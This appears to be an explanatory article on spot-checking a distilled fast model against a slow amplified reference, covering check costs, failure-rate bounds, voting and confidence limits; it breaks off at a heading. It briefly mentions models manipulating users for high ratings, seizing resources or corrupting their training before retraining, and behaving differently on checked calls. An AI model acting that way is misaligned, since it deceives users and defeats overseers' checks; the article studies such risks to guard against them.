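# Spot-Checking a Fast Learned Model Against Slow Reference Reasoning

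## Why a fast model is checked against a slow one

A developer can often get a better answer from a language model by calling it many times on pieces of a problem and combining the results. This is slow and uses a lot of computation, so developers train a fast model to give the same answers in one call and use it for everyday work. At that point, the developer doesn't yet know whether the fast model's answers match those of the slow process. Running the slow process on every input would settle this, but it would also cancel the savings. The practical option is a spot check, in which the developer runs the slow process on selected inputs and compares the two answers.

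The problem is built into iterated amplification, a training scheme for tasks too big for one person to do or even to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the scheme, and its examples of such tasks include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. On these tasks, developers tend to use an easily measured substitute, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a model that optimises the substitute hard enough may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification tries to get a training signal without the substitute by alternating two steps, amplification and distillation.

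### Amplification

Amplification builds a stronger but slower reasoner by splitting a question into parts and combining many calls to a weaker one. Christiano and colleagues use the example of deciding which of two public transit designs is better. A model that imitates human verdicts will repeat human misjudgements, and data on how real systems turn out takes ten years to arrive. So a person, H, instead asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each, and sends every subquestion to a separate copy of the current model, X. The cost question is split again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the construction question into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The answers are passed back up to H, who weighs them to reach a verdict, making value judgements such as how much risk to accept for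 a cheaper line.

H and the copies of X together form a composite system, written Amplify^H(X) in the paper. This system is the slow reference whose answers the fast model has to imitate.

A team of copies is not guaranteed to beat a single copy. The authors argue that it probably does, and that the gain can be small. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the single copy can still learn from them. They left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to later work. A language model can also do the splitting instead of a person. *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (2023) describes a program that uses three prompts in turn to make a language model list sub-problems, solve each one separately, and merge the solutions.

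### Distillation

Distillation trains a fast model to directly give the answers that the slow process would reach. In the transit case, each training example contains the question, including the two designs, and the final verdict, but not the subquestions. After enough examples, X produces a verdict on a new pair of designs in a single call.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* separates knowledge distillation in the narrower technical sense, where a small model learns to match a larger model's full table of output probabilities, from the looser current usage, where one model trains on another's outputs. The looser sense fits here, though the teacher is unusual in that it consists largely of copies of the student.

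The improved X then replaces the old one inside the slow reference, which improves the reference, and the cycle repeats. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, writes the loop as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where A[n] is the model after n rounds.

The loop is easy to verify by hand in a small case from the 2018 experiments. Let σ be a permutation of 64 elements (a fixed rule for shuffling them), and suppose we want to find σ^40(x), the place where element x ends up after 40 shuffles. Since σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)), the slow reference calls the model once to get y = σ^20(x) and again to get σ^20(y). If the model is correct for every power up to 31, the slow reference can use it to compute correct answers for powers up to 63 (odd powers need one extra shuffle). The model then trains on those answers until it can produce each one in a single call. Fully unrolling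 the recursion for σ^40(x) would take 40 separate look-ups.

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five algorithmic tasks of this sort. The fast model learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions from the expert, while ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-coded algorithm stood in for H throughout, and they say the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real questions.

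### The same pattern in current models

Training a fast model on the output of slower reasoning has since become routine. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calls this amortised inference, a term from cognitive science. The developer runs the slow reasoning once, for training, whereas a reasoning model reasons again at every query.

Deep Cogito, a company that publishes open models, uses the 2018 scheme's name. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* describes a loop of spending more computation to reach a better solution and then distilling the expensive thinking back into the model's parameters. In Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) the stated aim is a model that can guess the result of its own reasoning without carrying the reasoning out. Each of the four models in that release can answer directly or reflect first, so the fast model and the slow reference sit in the same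 set of weights, and a spot check amounts to switching reflection on for a sample of questions. (There is no human H in the company's account of the loop, which makes it a looser relative of the original than the name suggests.)

Other projects start with conversations among several models. *AgentArk* (2026) trains a single model on such debates, with the goal of having it propose, criticise and revise in one pass.

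In the best-known example, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek generated about 800,000 worked solutions with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, as TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) recounts. The solutions contained the whole chain of reasoning, including false starts, and the small models learned to write out reasoning of their own. The example is only partial because these models still reason step by step, though each step takes less computation.

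*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, says that imitation can now cheaply reproduce a stronger model's performance "mostly or fully". A spot check can help determine which applies to a given model.

### Why the copy differs from the original

In the 2018 experiments, the fast model was less accurate than the slow reference at every stage of training. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a consequence of imitation, since the model learns to match a target that improves as the model does. This explains a lag during training, but other causes can leave differences after training has finished.

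One reason to check the fast model is its limited capacity. It has a fixed number of parameters and a single pass in which to do what the slow reference spreads over many calls, so it will do some things less well. The mix of training questions, which the designer must choose, determines how the model allocates its capacity, and common kinds of question get most of it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, warns that purely fast models may overlook critical reasoning steps.

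Training also doesn't force the fast model to reproduce the decomposition, and the authors expect that it generally won't. It may instead learn rules of thumb that treat a problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, because splitting a problem up is often inefficient, but it makes the model harder to check. Suppose the transit model has learned that the design with more stations is better. This rule could match the slow reference on nearly every pair in the training set and fail on a pair where the extra stations are on a flood plain.

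Training sets are also too small to reliably include rare questions. OpenThoughts 3, a public reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts, according to RLHF Book. If a kind of question makes up one in ten million of the questions users ask, a training set of that size drawn at random from those questions would contain 0.12 examples of it on average, and would have about an 89% chance of containing none. In that case, the fast model would have to answer such a question without having trained on an example of it.

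The same problem is worse for inputs of an unfamiliar type. A model trained on rail and bus networks will return a verdict on a cable-car system. That verdict may be good, because neural networks often generalise, but training never compared the fast and slow answers on anything similar. The 2018 experiments avoided this problem because the researchers chose the distribution of questions and made sure that every subquestion also had a reasonable probability under it. Operators of a public service cannot control what people type in this way.

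The form of the training examples also matters. *Didactic to Constructive* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model directly on human expert solutions severely degrades its reasoning, apparently because experts write for readers and leave out small steps that the model needs. Deep Cogito remarks in a footnote that ordinary distillation without the chains of thought "is not useful". Slow references built from the model's own calls may suffer less from missing small steps, but the lack of chains of thought applies to them directly, since the original scheme trains on a bare question and verdict.

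A difference between the two answers does not always mean the fast model is wrong. The slow reference can also make mistakes, and *IMAGINE* (2025) claims that one small model, after end-to-end training, can surpass the multi-agent system it replaces. Here, "disagreement" therefore means only that the two answers differ, and "failure" means that the fast model's answer is wrong in the way the check is meant to rule out.

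### What checking costs

Let R be the compute needed for one slow reference answer divided by the compute needed for one fast answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple way to estimate R. A single model uses compute mainly to generate one response, while the compute used by a multi-agent process grows with the total length of its members' messages.

R varies widely. In the 2018 experiments, one amplification step took between 3 and 10 calls to X and as many to a second model that imitated H, so R was between 6 and 20 if a call to either model took the same compute. The number of calls grows quickly with the depth of the tree. If every question splits into ten for three levels, the total is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls.

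Current reasoning models reach similar ratios in a different way. A chart published by The Decoder shows an average output per benchmark question of 4,894 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Cogito v2.1 and 9,178 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These runs use roughly 100 and 180 times as many tokens as a 50-token direct answer from the same model, and a slow reference that combined ten of the shorter runs would come close to R = 1,000. Human thinking may be only a loose analogy, but it has a comparable spread. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists milliseconds for fast cognition and seconds to minutes for slow.

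Now set the cost of a fast answer at 1 and suppose the developer checks a fraction f of all answers. The running cost per answer becomes

1 + f × R.

Checking every answer (f = 1) takes 1 + R times the compute of running the fast model alone, which is slightly more than if the fast model had never been trained and the slow one answered everything. Checking a fraction 1/R of the answers exactly doubles the compute, so a developer willing to accept that increase can check one answer in a thousand when R = 1,000.

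| R | Cost of checking every answer | Share checked if the bill doubles | Checks per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 times the fast model alone | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 101 times | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 times | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 times | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

Doubling the computation is a generous allowance for a running service. A developer who allows only 10% extra computation can run a tenth of the checks in the last column, or 100 per million answers at R = 1,000. Slow answers add proportionally less computation in training because each one is used several times. Christiano and colleagues trained on each question-and-answer pair about ten times, and producing the pairs roughly doubled the total computation. Repeating a check doesn't help in the same way, because running the same question through the slow reference again provides very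 little information about the questions that nobody ran.

### Three claims a checker might want to make

How useful a thousand comparisons are depends on the claim they have to support. The weakest claim is that the average answer is good. To test it, the checker scores the model's answers to questions drawn from a stated distribution and accepts the claim if the mean score is high. This is enough for much ordinary work. If the transit model occasionally writes a poor report, someone notices and the developer adds the case to the training data, so little is lost.

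An average hides how errors are spread. If answers are scored from 0 to 1, a model that scores 0.999 on every question has the same mean as one that scores 1 on 999 questions and 0 on the thousandth. If that zero is for a bridge design that would collapse, the second model is much more dangerous to use. A checker may therefore want a claim about the failure rate instead, that the probability of failure on an input drawn from a distribution D is below some number ε. This claim depends on D and on how failure is defined, so a rate measured on last year's questions may not hold if the users or their questions change.

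The strongest claim is that no input causes a catastrophic failure, meaning one whose harm retraining cannot undo, whether the model was incompetent or used its competence for a bad end. For the transit model, the claim might be that it never approves a tunnel that will kill its passengers, however unusual the pair of designs it is given and whoever submitted them. This claim does not involve D or ε. It can be false even if the failure rate is one in a billion, and a rate that low gives no protection against someone who has found the one failing input and sends it deliberately.

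A single counterexample refutes the claim that the fast model matches the slow one on every input, but checking inputs one at a time can prove the claim only if every input is checked. Even the toy shuffling task has 64 factorial, or about 10^89, possible permutations.

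## How low the failure rate has to be

The checker should choose the maximum acceptable failure rate, ε, before drawing any sample. A checker who sees the result first may be tempted to accept whatever it is. The right ε depends on how much harm a failure does, how quickly the developer can retrain the model, and how many calls to the model go into one answer.

### When single failures matter little

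Paul Christiano, first author of the 2018 paper, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This is an assumption about the world in which the model works. It excludes, for example, cases where a model can corrupt its own training or seize resources before anyone can retrain it.

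In this setting, we can choose ε by comparing the cost of failures with the savings. Suppose each short report by the transit model saves a planner $2 of work, and a wrong report costs $20 to fix. At a failure rate of 1%, failures cost an average of 20 cents per report, a tenth of the saving. At 10%, they cost $2 per report, which cancels the saving.

Christiano also gives a formal version. The model receives inputs x[1], …, x[T] and produces outputs y[1], …, y[T], so T is the number of decisions. U[t](y) is the expected value of what follows if the model outputs y at step t and behaves as intended from then on. The symbol ρ stands for the largest difference that a single output can make to this value. The latency, k, is the delay before new data can affect decisions: the developer has time to train on everything up to step t before the model makes decision t + k. The goal is a total value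 within

O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned model (one that behaves as its developers intend) would have achieved. The O means "at most some constant times".

Dividing by T gives a permitted shortfall of ρk/√T per decision, which shrinks as the model makes more decisions. If ρ = $20, k = 100 and the constant is one, the permitted shortfall is $2 million over a million decisions, or $2 each, and $20 million over a hundred million decisions, or 20 cents each. The bound is only meaningful when ρk, the damage the model can do before retraining corrects it, is small compared with the total value at stake.

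Average performance is enough here because the developer can train on the decisions that actually come up, without anticipating the difficult ones. If users start asking about cable cars, the model may answer badly until the developer retrains it, but each bad answer does little harm.

The argument borrows from online learning theory, which studies predictions made one after another as data arrive. The usual proofs of a √T bound require a convex loss, which roughly means an error surface with a single valley, and neural networks don't have one. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them anyway and says the experiments he knows of are consistent with this. He also assumes that the training signal scores outputs correctly, so for a fast model, the slow reference has to be right.

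Low-stakes decisions can still add up to a bad outcome. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Such a world can still get steadily worse if people can't understand the pieces. If the slow reference also missed the harm, the fast model's average score would stay good throughout.

### What random checking does to the bound

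The goal above is easiest to reach if the developer sees how well every decision turned out. Christiano had cited a survey of online learning that assumed the learner sees its loss after every prediction. In an online exchange with him, the computer scientist Wei Dai doubted that this was true of iterated amplification. Christiano replied that the slow reference evaluates a random subset of the fast model's calls, which reveals the loss on those calls.

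Suppose the developer checks each call with probability x, regardless of its content. On average, the checked calls account for a share x of the total loss. If a theorem bounds the expected total loss on the checked calls by B, the expected total loss on all calls is at most B/x. Christiano describes this as the same bound with 1/x times more regret, where regret is how much worse a series of decisions does than the best rule in some comparison set.

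The price is lower than it looks, because B also falls when there are fewer checks. About xT calls get checked, so a square-root bound gives B = c√(xT) for some constant c, and the total becomes

B/x = c√(xT)/x = c√(T/x).

Checking one call in a thousand therefore raises the bound by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, compared with checking every call. The bound on the average loss per call is c/√(xT), which depends only on the number of checks, xT. Ten thousand checks give the same bound on the average whether the model answered a hundred thousand questions or a hundred million. These bounds hold only if the developer chooses which calls to check at random and the fast model does not behave differently on those calls.

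Learning theorists have studied this problem as label-efficient prediction, which *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) credits to a 2005 paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. The 2019 paper proves a regret bound proportional to √(Q·T·log K / n), where n is the number of checks, K is the number of rules in the comparison set, and Q measures how much the losses vary over time. If Q is as large as T and n = xT, this becomes √(T·log K / x), which grows like the bound derived above. The paper also proves lower bounds showing that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on n in general.

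A better bound is possible if a check also reveals the best answer in time to use it. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives regret of order T²·log K / n² for this case. With n = xT, this bound becomes log K / x², which doesn't grow with T. But at x = 1/1,000 it equals 10⁶·log K, and it becomes the smaller of the two bounds only after about 10⁹·log K calls.

The size of the comparison set, K, is a more serious difficulty. Dai worried that the set would be exponentially large and that the developer would need exponentially many checks. Christiano answered that the number of checks grows with the logarithm of K, and that demonstrations from the slow reference mean the model doesn't have to try outputs blindly. But even the logarithm is enormous. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so log K is about 11 billion. With a constant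 of one, the bound on the average loss would exceed the worst possible loss until the developer had made about 11 billion checks.

Christiano did not think he needed a provable bound at this point, since developers could see in practice whether the training was working. That seems right, but it means the theory only explains how the loss should scale, and developers have to measure the failure rate of a particular model.

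### What happens after deployment

Dai also asked what the bound would imply once training was over. If total regret is bounded, a model that had already reached the bound in training should make very few further errors, whatever inputs arrived later. Christiano agreed with the logic but called the plan "extremely infeasible", because the developer would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

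Dai then pointed out that a model whose regret is 1,000 below the ceiling could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the guarantee. Christiano accepted this too. He only wanted a lower bound on average performance over a long sequence, of which 1,000 questions may be a tiny fraction. This is good enough for a job that the model can repeat many times, such as testing another model for failures. It is much less adequate for a model that developers train for a while and then deploy. Christiano said that such a model could perform arbitrarily badly until developers add corrective data, which will generally be impossible for catastrophic failures.

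Dai's last worry was that errors that had not appeared in training might appear at any time after deployment, when human feedback could be "horribly slow" compared with the AI system. The developer would then have to hold the system back or continue without enough feedback. Christiano granted that new kinds of input could require more training, but said this was true of any machine learning system. He hoped to avoid the bottleneck by breaking questions down until the human had only very simple queries to answer, or none. He put the chance of this at more than 50%, assuming that iterated amplification works at all.

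The latency k accounts for much of this disagreement. A service that handles 1,000 calls per second and takes a week to retrain has a k of about 600 million. At that latency, ρk is small only if a single failure is almost harmless.

### When errors build up

The low-stakes calculation treats each output as a separate decision. Inside the slow reference, the fast model's outputs are parts of a single answer, and one bad part may spoil it. If an answer takes N calls, each call fails independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the result, then the answer fails with probability

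1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Keeping it under 1% requires p to be about 1 in 100,000. The permitted failure rate per call is roughly the permitted rate per answer divided by N.

| Calls per answer | Answers that fail if p = 0.001 | p needed to keep failed answers under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
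| 1,000 | 63% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | practically all | about 1 in 100 million |

A system with an excellent benchmark score can still be useless in a long process. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a benchmark of separate questions might count as solved at 99% accuracy. A system with that accuracy per step should fail after about 100 steps of a million-step task.

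Errors can also build up over rounds of training, because the spoiled answers become the next model's training examples. Suppose every answer takes ten calls and each new fast model fails as often as the slow reference it imitates. A failure rate of one in a billion then becomes one in 100 million after the first round, one in 1,000 after the sixth, and 63% after the ninth.

A real model may not copy its teacher's failures so faithfully. Richard Möhn's Farlamp project set out to study this by taking the code of the 2018 experiments and making the overseer, H, fail some of the time. In a first experiment with a tiny model and easy tasks, the fast model learned to be more reliable than the slow reference that was teaching it. A plausible explanation is that occasional random errors give a model no pattern to learn. (If H always failed on the same kind of question, there would be a pattern.)

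Möhn found this result encouraging, but said that his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. He left alignment research in 2020. The project's only main documents are that first report and an analysis of how to adapt the system to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs. Christiano had argued that reinforcement learning should be less sensitive to overseer failures, because an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the average score by only about 0.01, and the model should still avoid very bad actions. Farlamp's results don't show whether this holds over many rounds on hard tasks.

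The formula for N calls also assumes independent errors. If all the calls in an answer fail together or not at all, the answer fails with probability p, however large N is. If no two calls ever fail together, the probability is N × p, up to a maximum of 100%. For a thousand calls at p = 0.001, the true figure could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 100%. A developer who doesn't know how the errors are related should use N × p, which is always an upper limit. Errors that tend to occur together make a failed answer less likely, but they also make voting less effective at reducing errors.

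### Voting across copies

Christiano uses the term "reliability amplification" for trying to build a more reliable system out of several mostly reliable copies. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that he has an urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. A group of his copies might want this on only one day in a billion, because two copies are very unlikely to have the urge at once.

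Majority voting is the simplest method. If three copies each fail independently with probability p, at least two of them fail with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.01, this is about 0.03%, so tripling the computation reduces the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

Meyerson and colleagues used voting to get through the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with twenty disks and just over a million steps. They gave each step to a separate call and kept drawing answers until one was ahead of every other by a fixed number of votes, m. If a correct answer has probability q and competes with a single wrong one, the correct answer wins with probability

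q^m / (q^m + (1 − q)^m).

At q = 0.99 and m = 3, a step goes wrong about once in a million, so the whole task would succeed only about a third of the time. At m = 4, a step goes wrong about once in 96 million, and the task succeeds about 99% of the time. This takes roughly four calls per step. The system finished without an error, which is strong evidence that voting can work at this scale. But each step of the puzzle has an answer that a program can match exactly, and the experimenters specified the steps in advance.

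Most questions have more than one good answer, which makes voting harder. For such questions, Christiano proposes having three copies discuss the problem and each suggest an action. Each copy then approves the actions it finds acceptable, and the procedure picks at random from those with the most approvals. If each copy is bad with a small probability ε, the chance that two or more are bad is only about 3ε², while the chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. Without the approval step, a random choice among the three actions would pick the single bad copy's action a third of the time, and the group would fail about as often as one copy alone.

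So the good copies have to identify good proposals better than chance. If they cut the bad copy's share of wins from a third to a fifth, the failure rate falls to about 0.6ε. Repeating the procedure ten times, with each group of three acting as one member of the next group, would reduce it to about 0.006ε but would require 3^10 = 59,049 copies.

None of this helps if the copies can't recognise good proposals. Christiano describes a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random and nobody can tell which answer is bad. The failure rate then stays at 1%, no matter how many copies vote. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others may also win with proposals whose flaws they can't see. In a task with many steps, the copies have to share their plans as well as their votes, or choosing one copy's first move commits the group to that copy.

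Voting also takes time away from solving the problem, so it makes the system somewhat less capable. Suppose one round of voting divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while one round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. The two together make progress if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if amplification multiplies failures by 10 and voting divides them by 100, one round of voting offsets the failures added by two rounds of amplification. The scheme then gains capability as long as the voting reduces capability by less than those two rounds increase it. Christiano thought it "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing" that real procedures would meet the condition.

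Everything so far relies on the copies failing independently. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates redundancy with three instances of the same language model that analyse one patient's symptoms separately. The instances share the same weights, so if one misunderstands a rare disease, the others probably do too. Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures affect all copies at once. A vote among three copies then fails about 0.12% of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.1%.

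Even people who work separately make some of the same mistakes. The Chalmers University lecture notes *Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (2012) describe an experiment in which students separately wrote programs for the same task. The tests produced 21,257 single failures and 1,256 cases in which several programs failed on the same test, including two in which eight programs failed. The experimenters rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

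AI systems have more in common than those students did. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists shared weights, training processes and data as reasons why the outputs of AI research agents go wrong together. It argues that a safety assessment that misjudges these correlations can be flawed even if each piece of evidence is correct. Using different safety methods helps only if they have different weaknesses, since methods with exactly the same failure modes would provide no additional protection (*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, 2025).

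Meyerson and colleagues try to reduce shared errors by discarding answers with warning signs, such as bad formatting, before counting votes. This can catch some errors, but not wrong answers that are properly formatted.

Voting raises the failure rate on some questions. The formula above needs q to be greater than one half. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, a four-vote margin raises the failure rate on that question to about 84%. A low average failure rate doesn't rule this out. A developer who wants credit for voting should therefore measure the failure rate of the whole voting system rather than calculate it from the rate for one copy.

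### When one failure is too many

In a high-stakes setting, where a failure can be catastrophic, the failure rate has to be low enough that even one such failure is unlikely over the whole period of use. For T independent answers, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^T. This is the same formula as before, except that T counts all the answers the model will ever give instead of the calls in one answer. At p = one in a billion, a model that gives a billion answers has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophic failure. To keep that chance below 1%, p would have to be about one in 100 billion.

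Engineers of life-critical software have traditionally required a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. The number of random checks needed to confirm a failure probability p grows in proportion to 1/p, so testing quickly becomes impractical as the target gets lower.

For high-stakes cases, Christiano hopes to train a model that never fails catastrophically, even if it makes plenty of ordinary mistakes. He thinks this may be easier than getting every answer right, because the model can stay far away from anything irreversibly destructive. One critic objected that avoiding catastrophe can't be a separate part of the job when an AI system is doing something big, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war, since many small decisions that each look harmless could go wrong in a correlated way. Christiano replied that he was only trying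 to rule out what he thinks of as alignment failures, and accepted that the method would not cover everything.

The same critic wrote the combined goal as a formula:

V = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o)).

Here o is an input, π is the model's way of choosing outputs, a is the output it chooses, f scores ordinary performance, and c measures how catastrophic the model's behaviour is on an input. The first term is an average over the inputs the model receives, so a random spot check can estimate it. The second is a maximum over all possible inputs, and the input that produces it may be so rare that a random sample would almost certainly miss it.

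## Drawing a random sample and computing the bound

Once a developer has chosen ε, a random spot check can test whether the fast model meets it. We assume for now that the slow reference is always right, so the fast model fails exactly when the two answers differ. The checker must choose carefully what to sample, because the result applies only to that kind of input.

### Choosing what to draw

The checker must first decide what counts as one trial. If the transit model answers planners directly, a trial is one planner's question. If it works inside a larger decomposition, it mostly receives subquestions, such as the cost of a kilometre of tunnel. A sample of those estimates the failure rate per call, which can be much lower than the rate per answer. A developer who wants to make a claim about whole answers is better off sampling whole answers, if a slow reference can handle questions of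 that size.

A clean record on single steps can also support very different claims about a whole task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. In their example, the task has four steps and the agent has failed ten times out of ten at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single steps. That limit falls to ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

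Each trial must also be a case in which the failure could happen. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that an automatic check accepted none of 209 defective test cases. The test set also contained 62 sound cases, and an earlier version of the paper counted all 271, which gave an upper limit of 1.4% on the rate of wrong acceptance instead of 1.8%. The same mistake could be much larger for the transit model. If 10,000 sampled questions include 200 with an unsafe design, and the model approves none of those, only those 200 count as trials of whether it approves unsafe designs.

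Each input's chance of selection should be proportional to how often people use it. For example, a log might contain 1,000 distinct questions, one of which makes up 20% of all calls. If the model fails only on that question, a checker who removes duplicates before sampling will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, but users will get a wrong answer 20% of the time. Drawing at random from the list of calls, duplicates included, gives each question the right weight.

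Live records are usually a better source than a test set for this reason. A test set has the advantage that the developer can store the slow answers and reuse them for every new model, but it may look little like real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, prompts from the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the real queries. (The real queries came from ordinary users, so they don't show whether the test sets resemble real attacks.)

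### The bound from a clean sample

Suppose the checker draws n inputs independently and the fast model fails on none of them. If the model's failure rate is p, one check comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. We want the value of p at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

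p ≈ 3/n.

If the failure rate were any higher, a clean sample would be less than 5% likely, so the checker can rule out higher rates at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 for medical data. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who have had more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact equation gives 9.5%. At n = 300, the two are practically the same.

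Several recent evaluations of language models use the rule or its exact form. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases and claims a failure rate below about 0.5%. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule to decide when to stop collecting an agent's conversations. If 150 conversations in a row contain no new kind of situation, fewer than 2% of future conversations should contain one.

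The table shows how many clean checks each claim requires. The last column gives the equivalent number of fast answers for the 95% sample, assuming R = 1,000.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks for 95% confidence | Clean checks for 99% confidence | Cost in fast answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 30 million |
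| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 300 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 3 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 1.5 times as many checks, while lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

The number of checks soon becomes impractical for catastrophic failures. A model that gives a billion answers needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100 billion to keep the chance of any catastrophe under 1%. Confirming this would take 300 billion clean checks, so running the slow reference on every answer the model will ever give would take less computation. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give a similar example with a self-driving car that should crash at most once in 100 million miles. They note that the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to have reasonable confidence. Driving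 that far without a crash would give only 63% confidence, and reaching 95% would take 300 million crash-free miles.

### When the sample contains failures

One failure does not make the sample useless. The checker now looks for the failure rate at which a result this good or better would be 5% likely. With x failures in n checks, the upper limit is the p that solves

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05,

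where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = x and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n checks. This is the exact or Clopper-Pearson limit, and with x = 0 it reduces to the equation for a clean sample. For one failure in a large sample, it becomes e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, with m = np. The solution is m = 4.74, so the limit is 4.74/n.

A physics lecture from UC Davis recommends memorising the first few of these numbers. Auditors also use them to decide how far they can rely on a company's internal controls. The percentages below for 300 checks appear in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, and McGill University publishes both the one-sided and two-sided values.

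| Failures found | Upper limit | With 300 checks | With 30,000 checks | Two-sided upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.0% | 1 in 10,000 | 3.69/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.6% | 1 in 6,300 | 5.57/n |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.1% | 1 in 4,800 | 7.22/n |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 2.6% | 1 in 3,900 | 8.77/n |

The two-sided version splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses this version, so its upper limit after a clean sample is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. A checker who only wants to show that the rate is low can use the one-sided version, but should say so, because readers may otherwise compare the result directly with a two-sided limit.

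A checker who allows no failures in the sample may reject a good model. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has one-tenth the failure rate of a 1% target, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 checks. The checker can instead plan 775 checks and allow up to three failures. This supports the same 1% claim, and the model would pass about 99% of the time. The checker has to choose the plan before seeing any results, because adding checks until the result looks good weakens the 95% guarantee.

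Many evaluations instead use the normal distribution to calculate error bars, as the observed failure rate, p̂, plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This method is very inaccurate when failures are rare. If there are no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 0%, even though the sample can't prove that the model never fails. With one failure in 1,000 checks, the interval runs from about −0.1% to 0.3%, although the exact two-sided upper limit is 0.56%. A volume on auditing from the National Academies Press describes the same problem in accounts, where a sample often contains few wrong items or none.

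Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these intervals on simulated evaluations of language models. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They argue that the normal method works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but their simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For a very reliable model, the method's accuracy depends on the expected number of failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. When that happens, the normal interval contains only 0%, so the method misses the true rate at least 37% of the time.

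Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. Some caution is acceptable for a safety claim, because the Clopper-Pearson limit keeps its 95% guarantee whatever the true failure rate is. Their sample code for the Clopper-Pearson interval uses the two-sided default in SciPy, a Python library, so anyone who copies it will get the larger limits in the last column.

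### What 95% confidence means

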